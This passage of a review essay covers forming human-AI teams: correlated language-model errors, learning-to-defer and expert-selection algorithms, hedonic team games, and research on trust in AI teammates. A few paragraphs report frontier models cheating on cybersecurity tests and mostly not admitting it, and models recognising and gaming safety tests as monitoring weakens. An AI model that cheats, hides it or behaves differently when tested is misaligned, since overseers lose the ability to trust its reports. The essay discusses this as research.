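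*Multi-agent Team Formation* (Marcolino, Jiang and Tambe, 2013) studies a case closer to the manager's, in which agents vote on what to do. It compares a diverse team with a team of copies of the strongest agent, and applies its model to programs that play Go. The diverse team can outperform the copies, but only if at least one of its members does better than the strongest agent in some situations.

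In a made-up example, half of a set of yes-or-no questions are about text and half are about pictures. Agent M is the best overall, but agents P and Q are better with pictures. Within each kind of question, the agents' errors are independent.

| Team | Text | Pictures | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| M alone | 90% | 40% | 65% |
| P or Q alone | 50% | 75% | 62.5% |
| Three copies of M, by majority | 97.2% | 35.2% | 66.2% |
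| M, P and Q, by majority | 70% | 71.3% | 70.6% |

Voting makes the copies more accurate on text questions, which each copy usually gets right, but less accurate on picture questions, which each usually gets wrong. The mixed team does better overall, although two of its members, P and Q, are weaker than M. If P and Q were worse than M at both kinds of question, the copies would do better.

### How often do language models make the same errors?

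Real copies of a language model gain less from voting than the copies in that example, because they tend to fail on the same questions. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) tested groups of three copies on working out what a teammate believed in the card game Hanabi. Each copy of Claude Opus 5.5 was wrong in 11% of cases. All three were wrong at once in 9%, compared with 0.15% if their errors had been independent. The three copies were equivalent to only 1.11 independent observers, compared with 1.64 for three copies of the less accurate GPT-5.4-mini.

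Larger groups don't solve the problem. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), groups of 30 copies of a small language model made rough numerical estimates. On one set of questions, combining the estimates typically cut the error by 1.7%. If the copies' errors had been independent and as often too high as too low, the error would have fallen by 74% to 79%.

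Even models from different companies share many errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had guessed randomly among the wrong answers. Models from the same company shared wrong answers more often, and so did more accurate models, even those from different companies.

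These shared errors limit how accurate voting can be. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but the models that were wrong usually gave the same answer, so that answer often won the vote.

AI models' forecasting errors also tend to be more correlated than people's. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average error correlation of 0.77 between GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, and cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for people. The human figures come from earlier research, so part of the gap may be due to different questions. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) reports correlations of 0.53 to 0.69 between three models that judged how prediction markets should be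 settled.

#### When every member fails

Error rates and pairwise correlations don't determine how often all members of a larger team will be wrong together. If three agents are each wrong half the time and their errors are fully independent, all three are wrong on 12.5% of questions. But if either all three or exactly one is wrong on every question, and these four possible outcomes are equally common, the correlation between any two agents is still 0, yet all three are wrong on 25% of questions. If either none or exactly two are wrong, again with four equally common outcomes, the correlations are also 0, but all three are never wrong together.

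*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) shows that the all-wrong rate, the share of problems that every member gets wrong, limits the accuracy of any method that picks one of the members' answers. In a test of 67 models from 21 providers, every model failed on 5.2% of a set of mathematics problems, whereas a standard calculation from the pairwise correlations predicted 2.3%. The observed rate is a rough estimate because it rests on 17 problems. But it suggests that value functions built from pairs, such as the synergy graph, may miss failures that all members share.

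Chen also found that programs for choosing between models captured almost none of the possible gain. One of them, itself a language model, always picked the model with the best overall score. In one comparison, where the models were about equally good, a diverse group with a low error correlation did beat repeated answers from a single model.

A person may be more useful to add than a second model. Shi and colleagues found that errors correlated at 0.41 between people and models, compared with 0.60 between Sonnet and Gemini. Choosing perfectly between people and one of the models would have scored 78.1% to 79.1% on the held-out test items, compared with 74.9% for choosing perfectly between the two models. On tasks like these, a manager who already has M could gain more by adding Ben than by adding another company's agent. Ben should probably give his own answer before he sees M's, since the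 people who saw an AI's suggestions corrected fewer of its errors.

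## Which algorithms choose the members of mixed teams?

Ben's time costs money, so asking him about every case may not be worthwhile even if his errors differ from M's. In learning to defer, a model uses its own prediction for some cases and passes others to an expert, and it learns from past cases when asking the expert is worthwhile. David Madras and colleagues introduced the approach in 2018, and many later methods for adding people to an AI's work extend it or try to avoid its weaknesses.

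Suppose M sorts customer complaints, each wrongly sorted complaint costs the company 10, and the few minutes Ana needs to read a complaint cost it 1.

| Complaint | M is right | Ana is right | Expected cost with M | Expected cost with Ana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 95% | 95% | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Sarcastic | 70% | 90% | 3 | 2 |
| Garbled | 55% | 60% | 4.5 | 5 |

M should pass only the sarcastic complaint to Ana. A simpler rule, to pass on every case where M's confidence is low, would also send her the garbled one, where the errors she would prevent don't justify her time.

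Later versions choose among several experts. In *Forming Effective Human-AI Teams*, Hemmer, Schellhammer and colleagues (2022) trained a system that assigns each case to the AI or to one of several people. The method in *One-Stage Top-k Learning-to-Defer* (2025) can consult more than one expert on the same case. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) also chooses what extra information to acquire for the expert. That information may turn a poor choice of expert into the best one, so the system can't treat a person's accuracy as fixed.

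An inaccurate expert can also be useful if the errors are predictable. If Ben's sales forecasts are always 10% too high, the manager can correct them. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that learns such corrections while it decides whom to ask. Ben will look worse until the correction is right, and the method allows for this, whereas a system that judged him on those early results might stop asking him. On four streams of test data, the method's combined total of errors and fees was lower than that of seven methods that used experts' answers unchanged.

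Training these systems can be expensive because every expert usually has to answer every training example. With four analysts and 1,000 complaints, that means 4,000 answers. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025) describes this problem and proposes collecting only some of the answers. Standard deferral also assigns each case separately, so the system could send Ana 500 complaints in one day.

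### The greedy method and its accuracy bound

When M defers to Ana in the standard way, her answer replaces M's prediction, and any useful evidence in that prediction is lost. Subset selection always keeps M's prediction and chooses which people's answers to combine with it.

*On Subset Selection of Multiple Humans To Improve Human-AI Team Accuracy* (Singh, Jain and Jha, 2023) describes each person by a confusion matrix, a table of how often the person gives each answer for each correct category. Suppose the task is to sort complaints into billing, delivery and quality. Ana is right 80% of the time, Ben 60% and Cai 70%, and each person's errors are split evenly between the two wrong categories. For one complaint, the model M gives billing a probability of 60%, delivery 30% and quality 10%. Ana and Ben answer "delivery" and Cai answers "billing".

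For each person and category, the algorithm calculates the chance that the person would choose that category if it were correct, divided by the chance that they would choose any other. If delivery is correct, Ana's ratio is 0.8/0.2 = 4.

| Category | Ana | Ben | Cai | Product of ratios above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Billing | 0.11 | 0.25 | 2.33 | 2.33 |
| Delivery | 4 | 1.5 | 0.18 | 6 |
| Quality | 0.11 | 0.25 | 0.18 | None |

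It then picks the category with the largest product, which is delivery, and selects the people whose ratio for delivery is above 1, Ana and Ben. To combine their answers with M's, it multiplies M's probability for each category by the chance that Ana and Ben would both answer as they did. After rescaling, delivery has a probability of 91%.

The method rests on a lower bound for the team's accuracy:

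P(team is right) ≥ P(product of ratios > (1 − m)/m)

Here m is M's probability for the correct category, and the ratios are the selected people's ratios for that category. If the complaint is about delivery, the right-hand threshold is 0.7/0.3 = 2.3. The product is 6, which is above the threshold, so the team gets the answer right. Nobody knows the correct category in advance, so the algorithm uses the category with the largest product instead.

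The bound relies on people rarely giving an answer when it is wrong. An analyst who says "delivery" 95% of the time, whatever the complaint, has a ratio of 19 for every category. The algorithm would always select this analyst, and the bound would imply high accuracy, although the analyst's answer contains no information about the complaint.

More seriously, the algorithm drops Cai because she disagrees. With her answer included, the probability of delivery would be 71%. If the confusion matrices are correct and the errors are independent, 71% is the right figure, so leaving her out makes the team overconfident. A manager deciding which complaints to recheck would lose the best warning sign.

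Singh and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10H, a set of 10,000 small photographs in ten categories, with about 50 people's answers for each photograph. The AI was right 56.74% of the time, and the groups had 4 to 15 people. The researchers compared the method with using everyone, using a random subset, and an impractical version that is given the correct answer. According to *Combining Human AI Predictions*, a summary of the work, combining everyone's answers can lead to poor accuracy. With correct matrices and independent errors, an extra answer could never reduce accuracy on average, so the loss must come from badly estimated matrices or from errors that people share.

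### PLACO and the cost of people's time

The greedy method needs everyone's answer before it can choose whose answers to use, so it saves no time. In *PLACO*, Mallela, Kumar and colleagues (2026) try to choose people before asking them. PLACO predicts each person's answer from M's probabilities and the person's confusion matrix, then uses the predicted answers to estimate each person's value for the case. It asks only the people whose estimated value is high enough and combines their real answers with M's prediction.

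The predictions matched people's answers only about 25% to 35% of the time, yet the selected groups did well. This may be because PLACO's formula selects everyone who is right more than half the time, for every case, when each person is equally accurate in every category and their errors are evenly spread. It would then ask Ana, Ben and Cai about every complaint, and would save money only by leaving out a colleague who is usually wrong. A manager could apply that rule without an algorithm. PLACO can do more when people are better at some categories than others, for example if Ben is reliable on billing but not on delivery.

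Mallela and colleagues tested PLACO on CIFAR-10H and on ImageNet-16H, which has 16 categories. They simulated pools of 5, 7, 10 or 15 people, with accuracies from 30% to 90% and a random fee for each person. PLACO was about as accurate as the greedy method at a much lower cost, since the greedy method pays everyone. A version with a strict budget of about a tenth of the average cost of asking everyone was less accurate, but it improved as the pool grew.

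The AI systems in these tests were right only 57% and 43% of the time, so almost any competent person could help. The results are little help in deciding whom to consult when the AI is better than most of the people.

### Narrowing the choices first

*Conformal Set-based Human-AI Complementarity with Multiple Experts* (Paat and Shen, 2025) uses the AI to shorten the list of possible answers. Conformal prediction builds a list that contains the correct answer with a chosen probability, such as 99%. The method uses cases with known answers to find how low the AI's probability for the correct answer tends to fall. If that probability was at least 20% in 99% of those cases, the list for a new case includes every category with a probability of 20% or more. With M's probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, the list would contain only billing and delivery. The 99% is an average over cases, so the list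 may be much less reliable for an unusual complaint.

Everyone first answers from the full set of categories. The algorithm drops anyone whose answer is not on the shorter list and applies the greedy method to the rest. The selected people then choose again from the shorter list, and the majority decides.

Paat and Shen compared their method with earlier ones on CIFAR-10H, using five people and three image classifiers. One person alone was right about 95.2% of the time.

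| Method | DenseNet | ResNet | PreResNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 96.29% | 92.70% | 94.41% |
| Greedy method of Singh and colleagues | 95.15% | 95.18% | 95.25% |
| Best earlier method | 97.93% | 97.23% | 97.56% |
| Conformal method | 98.48% | 98.48% | 98.10% |

The gain over the best earlier method is between 0.5 and 1.3 percentage points. With ResNet, that removes almost half of the remaining errors. But Paat and Shen simulated people's choices from a shortened list rather than collecting them, using a formula that assumes people keep their relative preferences among the remaining answers. The method also takes more of people's time than the greedy method, because everyone answers once and the selected people answer twice.

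### Which parts of a decision need a person?

A manager could also ask a person about only part of a case. *When Should Humans Step In?* (Tan, Sagan and colleagues, 2026) studies this in peer review. It divides a review into ten aspects, such as originality and clarity. An AI scores all ten, and a rule determines which ones go to human reviewers.

In its simplest form, the rule gives each aspect the value

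β² × (variance of the human score that the AI's scores can't predict)

where β measures how strongly that unpredicted part affects the final decision. If the AI always scores originality two points too high, the variance is zero, because subtracting two points solves the problem. If it gives nearly every paper the same score for originality, a person's view is much more useful.

Tan and colleagues used 3,408 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine learning conference, in 2019 and 2021. They tried to predict the average score reviewers gave each paper, on a scale from 1 to 10. The table shows the average error with GPT-5-mini as the AI.

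| Information used | Average error |
|---|---|
| Score requested directly from the AI | about 1.87 |
| AI's scores for the ten aspects, fitted to past reviews | about 0.70 |
| Human views on all ten aspects | 0.481 |
| AI's scores plus human views on three aspects | 0.475 |

When the rule had to choose three aspects, it picked the same ones for every paper: the evidence for the claims, originality and significance. A fixed list of those three did equally well. Sending people the aspects where the AI was most likely to disagree with them did clearly worse. In this setting, the manager would need an algorithm only once, to find the list.

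The rule never selected ethics because under 4% of reviews discussed it, so the human scores hardly varied and the formula gave them almost no value. Tan and colleagues recommend that an organisation reserve such aspects for people in advance, which adds one question per paper and barely changes the error.

These figures are probably optimistic. A language model extracted the human views from old reviews, so no reviewer answered questions about selected aspects, and the scores to be predicted came from those same reviews. When the researchers used one reviewer's views to predict the other reviewers' scores, three aspects still provided 89% to 95% of the improvement that all ten gave over the AI alone.

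### Independent errors, known accuracy and separate answers

The methods that combine people's answers multiply probabilities, which is correct only if errors are independent once the right category is known. If Ben had copied Ana's answer in the complaints example, his answer would add no information, and the probability of delivery would be 77% instead of the 91% the algorithm calculates.

A badly worded complaint is hard for everyone, so team members are likely to make some of the same errors even if nobody copies. Shi and colleagues found such shared errors between people and models. The PLACO tests could not reveal the harm these errors do, because each simulated person had the same chance of being right on every picture, including those the AI got wrong. Paat and Shen acknowledge that experts may not be independent, because they influence one another.

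The methods also need detailed estimates of each person's accuracy. A confusion matrix for ten categories contains 90 separate numbers per person, and one for 16 categories contains 240. Mallela and colleagues used 5,000 labelled training cases in their cost comparison on CIFAR-10H. The manager is unlikely to have 5,000 complaints that all four analysts have sorted and someone else has checked. People's accuracy may also change as they learn.

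Finally, the calculations treat each answer as a separate judgement. Ana's confusion matrix describes how she sorts complaints alone, so it may be wrong once she has seen M's suggestion or talked to Ben. Montreuil and colleagues make a related assumption, that asking for an answer doesn't affect the outcome. This is true of a weather forecast but less safe for a sales forecast, since a low one might lead the company to cut its advertising.

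### Teams formed by preference

All the methods so far assign people to cases without using their preferences. In a hedonic game, each member ranks the teams they could belong to, and the result is a division of the whole pool into teams. The main concern is stability. A division is Nash stable if no member would rather move to another team or work alone, and core stable if no group of members would all prefer to leave and form their own team.

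A simple way to describe preferences is to give each member a weight for every possible teammate and add up the weights. *Open Ad Hoc Teamwork with Cooperative Game Theory* (2024) uses this form for artificial agents. Suppose Ana values working alone at 2 and working with M at 1, while M has a value of 0 for working alone and 1 for working with Ana. Neither division is Nash stable, because Ana leaves if they are together and M joins her if they are apart.

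Caskurlu, Kizilkaya and Ozen (2020), in *Hedonic Expertise Games*, avoid this problem with a model in which all members of a team value it equally and an extra member never makes it worse. They rank teams by how well the members' expertise fits together, and prove that there is always a way to divide people into teams that is both Nash stable and core stable. But the manager has seen that an agent can take more time to check than it saves, so an extra member can make a real team worse.

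Members may not know or reveal the right numbers either. Valizadeh and Telikani, in *Online Learning for Decentralized Multi-Agent Planning in Repeated Hedonic Skill Games*, call it unrealistic to assume that members fully know what tasks require, and study members who learn over repeated rounds. If Ana can get a better team by hiding whom she likes, a method that relies on her stated preferences will produce the wrong teams. Wright and Vorobeychik (2015), in *Mechanism Design for Team Formation*, tested four procedures for collecting preferences. In experiments, one of their own gave people little reason to lie, but they could not prove that it always would.

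#### What is a preference for a machine?

Ana's preference matters partly because she may know things about her colleagues that the manager doesn't, and because she may work badly or resign if the manager ignores her wishes. M can't resign, and someone chose its weight of 1 for working with Ana or a training process produced it. If the weight predicts how well they will work together, it is an estimate of the team's value, and the manager should check it against results. If M's supplier set it to increase use of the product, it reflects the supplier's interests.

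Stability therefore means little for M. The manager can change M's weights or run a copy of M in each team, so there is no need to keep M from wanting to leave. It makes more sense to count only the people's preferences, including those about working with M.

The AI agent people prefer may not be the one that gets the best team results. *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025) describes a study in which 241 people played Hanabi with AI partners. Other measures, such as how varied the AI's actions were, were better predictors of people's preferences than the team's final score. An algorithm that maximises the score may therefore choose partners people dislike, and one that follows their preferences may lower the score.

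### Are people and AI agents equal candidates?

Some methods treat people and AI agents alike. In learning to defer, an expert can be a person or another model, and each is a source of answers with a fee and an error rate. The manager could list both Ben and a second AI agent as experts and let the system learn when to use each. In hedonic games, people and agents both have preferences. The greedy method, PLACO and the conformal method choose only people, and they can't leave the AI out even when it makes the team worse.

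Treating people and AI agents alike ignores known differences between them. A second agent may share most of M's errors, its supplier can change it overnight, and it can answer any number of cases at once. The methods above choose whom to ask and how to use the answers, but apart from hedonic games they do not model members who work on a task together, so they suit sorting complaints much better than writing a report.

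### Designers who built their own teams

Lim, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Human–Multi-Agent Team Formation for Creative Work*, watched people form teams without an algorithm. Twelve designers from South Korean technology companies each used a program called CrafTeam to build a team of themselves and two to five AI agents. They chose the team's size, who reported to whom, each member's role, the agents' personalities and a set of shared guidelines. They spent 15 minutes developing ideas with the team, reviewed how it had gone and changed the team. Each designer did this three times, for a total of 36 teams.

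Most designers wanted the agents to produce and improve ideas with little help. Some made an agent a manager, but these managers gave feedback without deciding anything. One designer said, "we felt like we were going in circles". Most designers moved towards directing the agents themselves. On average, they started 1.5 feedback conversations in the first round and 3.2 in the third.

The teams' structure changed less than the interviews suggest. The number of teams with a single level of leadership, usually with the designer in charge of every agent, rose from six to eight of the twelve. Only two designers ever put an agent at the top of the team.

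The designers also found that extra agents often repeated each other's ideas. One compared the team to "running three GPTs in parallel". The designers responded by giving agents narrower roles and more varied personalities, and some said it made more sense to replace a weak agent than to help it improve. Agents rated the team's ideas at about 5.4 out of 7 in every round, while the designers' ratings rose from 3.1 to 4.5. The agents' ratings would therefore have been a poor value function for choosing between teams.

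Lim and colleagues did not measure the quality of the ideas independently or compare the final teams with a control group, so the higher ratings could reflect practice with the program. Newer agents may also be better at making decisions. Still, the designers could create any candidate they wanted, a choice that the algorithms leave out. They spent much of their effort deciding who would lead and what each agent would do.

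The designers also had to read and correct what the agents produced, and one of them struggled to keep up with three agents. None of the algorithms accounts for this work. PLACO assigns a cost to each answer a person gives, but not to the time people spend checking agents' output. For the manager, an agent that costs almost nothing to run could still be the most expensive member to add if Ana has to supervise it.

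## Does trust between team members work the same way towards an AI?

How much of M's work Ana checks depends partly on how much she trusts it. Trust is an emergent state, so the manager can't select for it directly. Teams of people who trust each other tend to perform better. Whether the value function for mixed teams should also include trust depends on what trust in an AI is based on and whether the AI deserves it.

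### Ability, benevolence and integrity

Psychologists often use the definition of trust from *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995). It is a willingness to be vulnerable to another party because one expects that party to do something important, whether or not one can monitor or control them. Ana trusts Ben in this sense if she is willing to send his figures to a client unchecked, knowing she will be blamed for any mistake.

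In the model, Ana's trust depends on how she sees three of Ben's qualities:

- Ability: his skills in a particular area. Ana may trust Ben with statistics but not with a phone call to an important client.
- Benevolence: his wish to do her good, apart from any profit to himself. Mayer and colleagues give the example of a mentor who helps a younger colleague without having to and without a reward.
- Integrity: whether he keeps to principles that she accepts. She judges this from how consistent he has been, what others say about him and whether his actions match his words.

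A lack of any one of these can undermine trust. If Ben is skilled and honest but doesn't care about Ana, she may not tell him about a mistake she has made. Her general tendency to trust people also affects how much she trusts him, especially before she knows anything about him. Mayer and colleagues expect integrity to matter most early on, when Ana can ask others about Ben, and benevolence to matter more once she has seen how he treats her.

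They also distinguish trust from predictability and cooperation. A boss who always punishes employees for bringing bad news is predictable, but employees won't trust that boss with bad news. People can also cooperate without trusting each other, for example because a manager would punish cheating.

### Trust and performance in human teams

*Trust and team performance* (De Jong, Dirks and Gillespie, 2016) combined 112 studies of 7,763 teams. Trust between members correlated with performance at 0.30, about as strongly as average mental ability does. Under the same bell-curve assumption as before, if two teams were picked at random, the one with more trust would do better about 60% of the time.

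Good results can also create trust, so the two could be correlated even if trust had no effect on performance. De Jong and colleagues found that the relationship remained after they accounted for a team's past performance and its trust in its leader, which makes this explanation less likely. But these studies can't show that trust causes better performance, as ScienceForWork's *Trust*, a summary for managers, points out.

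The relationship was weakest in teams whose members could finish their tasks independently, and strongest in teams where a few people made the decisions and relied on others to carry them out. If the same were true of mixed teams, trust would matter a great deal when Ana hands work to M.

Morrissette (2020), in *Trust and performance in business teams*, criticises the meta-analysis for treating teams, firms, school districts and schools as equivalent. But Morrissette's *Team trust and team performance*, which combined 84 studies of real teams in education and business, found a similar correlation of 0.34, with large differences between studies. Some of these differences may come from how trust was measured, since another review, *Measuring team trust*, counted 46 measures of it.

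The link between trust and results is less clear in mixed teams. *Position* (2026), a paper on AI agents in scientific teams, lists as open questions how trust and over-reliance affect a team's results.

### Calibrated trust

Trust is calibrated when a person relies on a team member as much as the member's reliability warrants. A team can over-rely, by accepting work that is wrong, and at the same time under-rely, by rejecting or rechecking work that is right.

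Suppose M prepares 100 figures for a report, 80 routine and 20 unusual. M gets 2 of the routine figures and 8 of the unusual ones wrong. Checking a figure costs 1 and always finds any error, and each error that reaches the client costs 10.

| What Ana checks | Checks | Errors that reach the client | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 10 | 100 |
| Half the figures, at random | 50 | 5 | 100 |
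| Everything | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 20 routine figures | 20 | 9.5 | 115 |
| The 20 unusual figures | 20 | 2 | 40 |

In this example, the amount of trust makes no difference if Ana chooses her checks at random. She does much better if she checks the unusual figures, because a check costs 1, while an unchecked figure costs an average of 4 if it is unusual and only 0.25 if it is routine. Ana trusts the same amount in the last two rows, accepting 80 figures unchecked in each, but one row costs almost three times as much as the other.

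People can also trust a colleague too much. But a person who is unsure will often say so or ask for help, and Ana has years of practice at reading these signs. She has much less practice with M, whose mistakes may be worded as fluently as its correct answers.

### Do the three qualities apply to an AI member?

Mayer and colleagues' definition covers only parties that seem to act with a will of their own, whether or not they have one. Their model may therefore describe how Ana comes to trust M even if M has no will, feelings or principles. But the signs she relies on may not be good evidence of how M will behave.

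Ability is the easiest of the three to apply to an AI. Ana can compare M's answers with the correct ones, and the trust model already treats ability as specific to an area. The main danger is still that she will assume M can do easy tasks because it can do hard ones.

#### Benevolence without a stake

Benevolence is harder to apply because it implies an attachment to a particular person. A mentor's help is evidence of attachment partly because the mentor could have spent the time on something else. M helps everyone who has access to it and gives up nothing to do so. If Ana asks whether M wants the best for her, it may be more useful to consider its supplier, which decides what to train it for and usually has a profit motive.

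Training can still make a model reliably helpful. But Ana also needs M to be honest, and having no salary or reputation to protect doesn't guarantee that, so M isn't necessarily safer than a colleague. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports on tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that studies advanced AI. All five leading models the institute tested cheated on cybersecurity tasks, and most did not admit it when asked.

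#### Integrity and new versions

Those results also concern integrity, since the models' statements didn't match their actions. In principle, the manager could have better evidence about M's integrity than about Ben's. Thousands of people may use the same version of M, so a failure at another company is some evidence of how M would behave here, although different instructions and tools can change its behaviour.

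That evidence loses much of its value when the supplier replaces the model. Ben's record of honesty still counts after he takes a training course, because he is still the same person. A new version of M may have the same name, account and writing style but behave differently when it can't finish a task. Ana could easily keep trusting it without noticing that her evidence was about the old version.

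Past conduct is also weaker evidence if a model behaves differently when it recognises a test. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that in a few months Chinese models went from showing almost no awareness of being tested to nearly matching American ones. DeepSeek's V4 Pro, for example, wrote in its reasoning that a scenario was probably fictional. A job applicant also behaves well at an interview, but the manager can then watch the new employee at work. This may be getting harder to do with AI agents. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (AI Security Institute, 2026) reports that several properties that make monitoring possible are weakening.

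However, the manager doesn't have to rely on M's character, because limits on what M can open, change or send reduce the harm it can do. Mayer and colleagues would call this cooperation without trust. It often makes sense for an AI member, but Ana has to spend time on each approval.

### An experiment with a pretend AI

*Would you trust an AI team member?* (Georganta and Ulfert, 2024) compared trust within human-AI teams with trust within all-human teams. The researchers ran one experiment with 247 teams of two and another with 106 teams of three. The students in each team played employees of a smartphone company and had to agree on the features of a fitness app, first for one group of customers and then for another. Each member had information that the others lacked, and they could communicate only by text.

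In the mixed teams, the researchers told everyone that the software developer was an AI system, but a student played the part because the AI of the time could not hold a natural conversation. Developers in both kinds of team had practised writing as people would expect a chatbot to write, including sticking to facts and avoiding emotions.

The researchers measured two kinds of trust in the developer. Cognitive trust is based on judgements of competence and reliability, and affective trust on emotional bonds. The table shows the other members' average ratings for trust, on a scale from 1 to 5, and for how much they identified with the team, on a scale up to 7.

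| Rating | Pairs, "AI" developer | Pairs, human developer | Threes, "AI" developer | Threes, human developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive trust in developer | 3.95 | 4.25 | 3.93 | 3.95 |
| Affective trust in developer | 3.40 | 3.51 | 3.21 | 3.44 |
| Identification with team | 4.66 | 5.23 | 5.30 | 5.28 |

In teams of two, people had less cognitive trust in the supposed AI and identified less with the team. Trust in the team as a whole was also slightly lower (3.80 compared with 4.00), but this difference could be due to chance. In teams of three, none of the differences was statistically significant. Mixed teams performed about as well as human teams in both experiments.

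Georganta and Ulfert also concluded that people in pairs trusted the AI less because they saw it as less trustworthy. The evidence for this is weak. The estimated effect was only just distinguishable from zero, and in the paper's correlation table, the correlation between having an AI partner and seeing the partner as trustworthy is 0.01.

#### Do theories of human trust carry over?

In the teams of three, people who saw their teammates as trustworthy and similar to themselves trusted them more, and in turn trusted the team more. This was true whether or not the team included a supposed AI. Georganta and Ulfert conclude that theories of human teams are a useful starting point for mixed teams, although the differences in pairs call for more research. They go further in their advice to practitioners, stating that mixed teams develop trust in a similar way to human teams.

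There is a good case for this conclusion, because people have only one set of habits for judging teammates and may well apply it to anything that talks and contributes to the work. Having a third member might also make it less important that one of the others is a machine, and Georganta and Ulfert suggest introducing AI members into teams with at least two people.

The opposing reading is that the experiments tested only how people respond to the label "AI", because the supposed AI was a person who understood the task, wanted the team to do well and could earn extra money if it did. An actual AI might not have the same understanding or motivation. The experiments show that people can trust a supposed AI like this one almost as much as a human teammate, but they can't show whether people would be right to trust a language model. The human teammates in the comparison had also practised writing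 like chatbots, which probably made them seem less warm than usual.

Even the effect of the label is uncertain. Students who pretended to be the AI in pairs also reported less trust in their partners than other developers did, although they knew everyone was human. Pretending to be a machine may have changed how they wrote or felt, so their partners' lower trust could partly be a response to their behaviour.

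The finding of "no difference" in teams of three is also weaker than it sounds, because the gap in affective trust was larger there (0.23) than in pairs (0.11), though either gap could be due to chance. The experiments also don't support adding a bonus for trust to the value function, because team trust had almost no correlation with performance (0.10 in pairs and 0.06 in teams of three).

On balance, the experiments support using the human model to predict how people will feel about an AI member at first, but they don't support using those feelings to predict how well the AI will work.

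### How trust changes over time

Trust tends to build over time in human teams, but trust in AI members tends to fall, according to *AI-teaming*, a review by Schmutz, Outland and colleagues (2024). They attribute the fall to people expecting too much of the AI at first. They also found that people generally trust a new human member more than a new AI. Chess is an exception, probably because everyone knows that computers play it far better than people.

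If Ana expects M to be right 95% of the time and it is right only 80% of the time, she should trust it less. A fall in trust becomes a problem if one striking mistake leads her to ignore M altogether. Schmutz and colleagues also warn that many of the AI "members" in these studies were tools, so the pattern may not hold for agents that take initiative.

#### Five weeks with an AI teammate

*Out of sync* (Nixon, Choi and colleagues, 2026) studied such an agent with 17 student teams. Each team held weekly online discussions with an AI teammate called Alex Ivy, which ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and decided when to speak. In nine teams it challenged ideas that everyone had accepted quickly, and in the other eight it encouraged quiet members to contribute.

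Students' ratings of how helpful Alex was followed what it did in each session, and how much they had trusted AI before the course made little difference. This fits Mayer and colleagues' view that a general tendency to trust matters mainly before people have any evidence. The result suggests that people update their opinion of an AI team member from week to week, although the students were rating helpfulness rather than trust.

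The students rated the supportive version as less helpful in every session, yet they called it a teammate more often. Teams with the supportive version rated their own collaboration lower than the other teams did at the start, but higher by the end. A manager who asked only about helpfulness after the first week might have removed the agent whose teams later reported better collaboration. The study had only 17 teams and no independent measure of their work, so it doesn't prove that the supportive agent was better, but it does give a reason to ask teams more than once.

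The researchers changed Alex's instructions after the first session and advise anyone who does this to record the changes. With a record of M's versions, the manager could tell which of Ana's experiences still apply.

#### Choosing and muting AI teammates

People had a stronger reason to judge their AI teammates accurately in the quiz tournament reported in *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026). Its 23 experienced players formed nine teams. Before each game, each team chose two AI agents from a pool of 16. The players knew the agents only by nickname, so they had to learn about them by watching them play.

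In one part of the game, an agent could answer without asking its team, and a wrong answer could lose points and stop the team from answering the question. Players could mute an agent to prevent this. One agent answered "Willy Wonka" with 90% confidence to a question whose answer was Christ, and its team immediately asked to mute it.

Eight of the nine teams scored more by muting agents than they would have by leaving them on. They gained 79% of what someone who knew all the results in advance could have gained. But only 9% of mutings came at the best moment, while 73% came too late, often after the agent had lost points, and 18% came too early. Most timing errors were therefore cases of too much trust, although the early mutings were further from the best moment.

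In another part, players gave their own answer, saw suggestions from both agents and then gave a final answer. They failed to adopt a correct suggestion in 3.9% of opportunities and gave up a correct answer for a wrong suggestion in 1.7%. But when one agent agreed with their wrong answer and the other was right, they failed to adopt the correct answer 64.5% of the time. Agents that share people's errors can therefore do more harm than you would expect from their accuracy, because they make people more confident in a mistake.

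The players were also more likely to trust explanations that contained quotations or superficially resembled the question, although coherent reasoning was a better sign that an answer was correct. The agents' stated confidence was almost useless for deciding who was right when people and AI disagreed. Practice seemed to help, since errors in this part fell from 28% to 18% over the rounds.

These agents ran on older models, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and newer models may state their confidence more accurately. The players also found out quickly whether an answer was right. An analyst who waits months to learn whether a forecast was good would probably adjust her trust much more slowly.

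### Trust between AI agents

A team with two agents also depends on how much they check each other. Chen (2026), in *Trust Between AI Agents*, studied this in a survival game where checking a teammate's work used up resources but accepting a wrong answer could be fatal. Chen measured trust as how much less a model checked than a version of the same model with no memory of earlier rounds.

When a teammate was always reliable, four of the six models (GPT-5.1, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6) reduced their checking by roughly 60% to 85%. The other two, both smaller models, hardly adjusted. The models that learned to trust decided faster and got better results. Constant checking was associated with indecision and did not make the other models safer. When a teammate failed, some models checked that teammate more closely, but others became more cautious towards the whole team.

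Trusting a perfect teammate was bound to help, so a teammate that is right most of the time would be a harder test. The method is still useful because it measures what members do. *Building and Measuring Trust between Large Language Models* (2025) compared questionnaires and investment games with a test of how easily one model could persuade another. It concluded that the questionnaires and games can hide deeper vulnerabilities. For example, a model might give moderate answers to a questionnaire about trust and still accept bad advice.

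### How should a value function treat trust?

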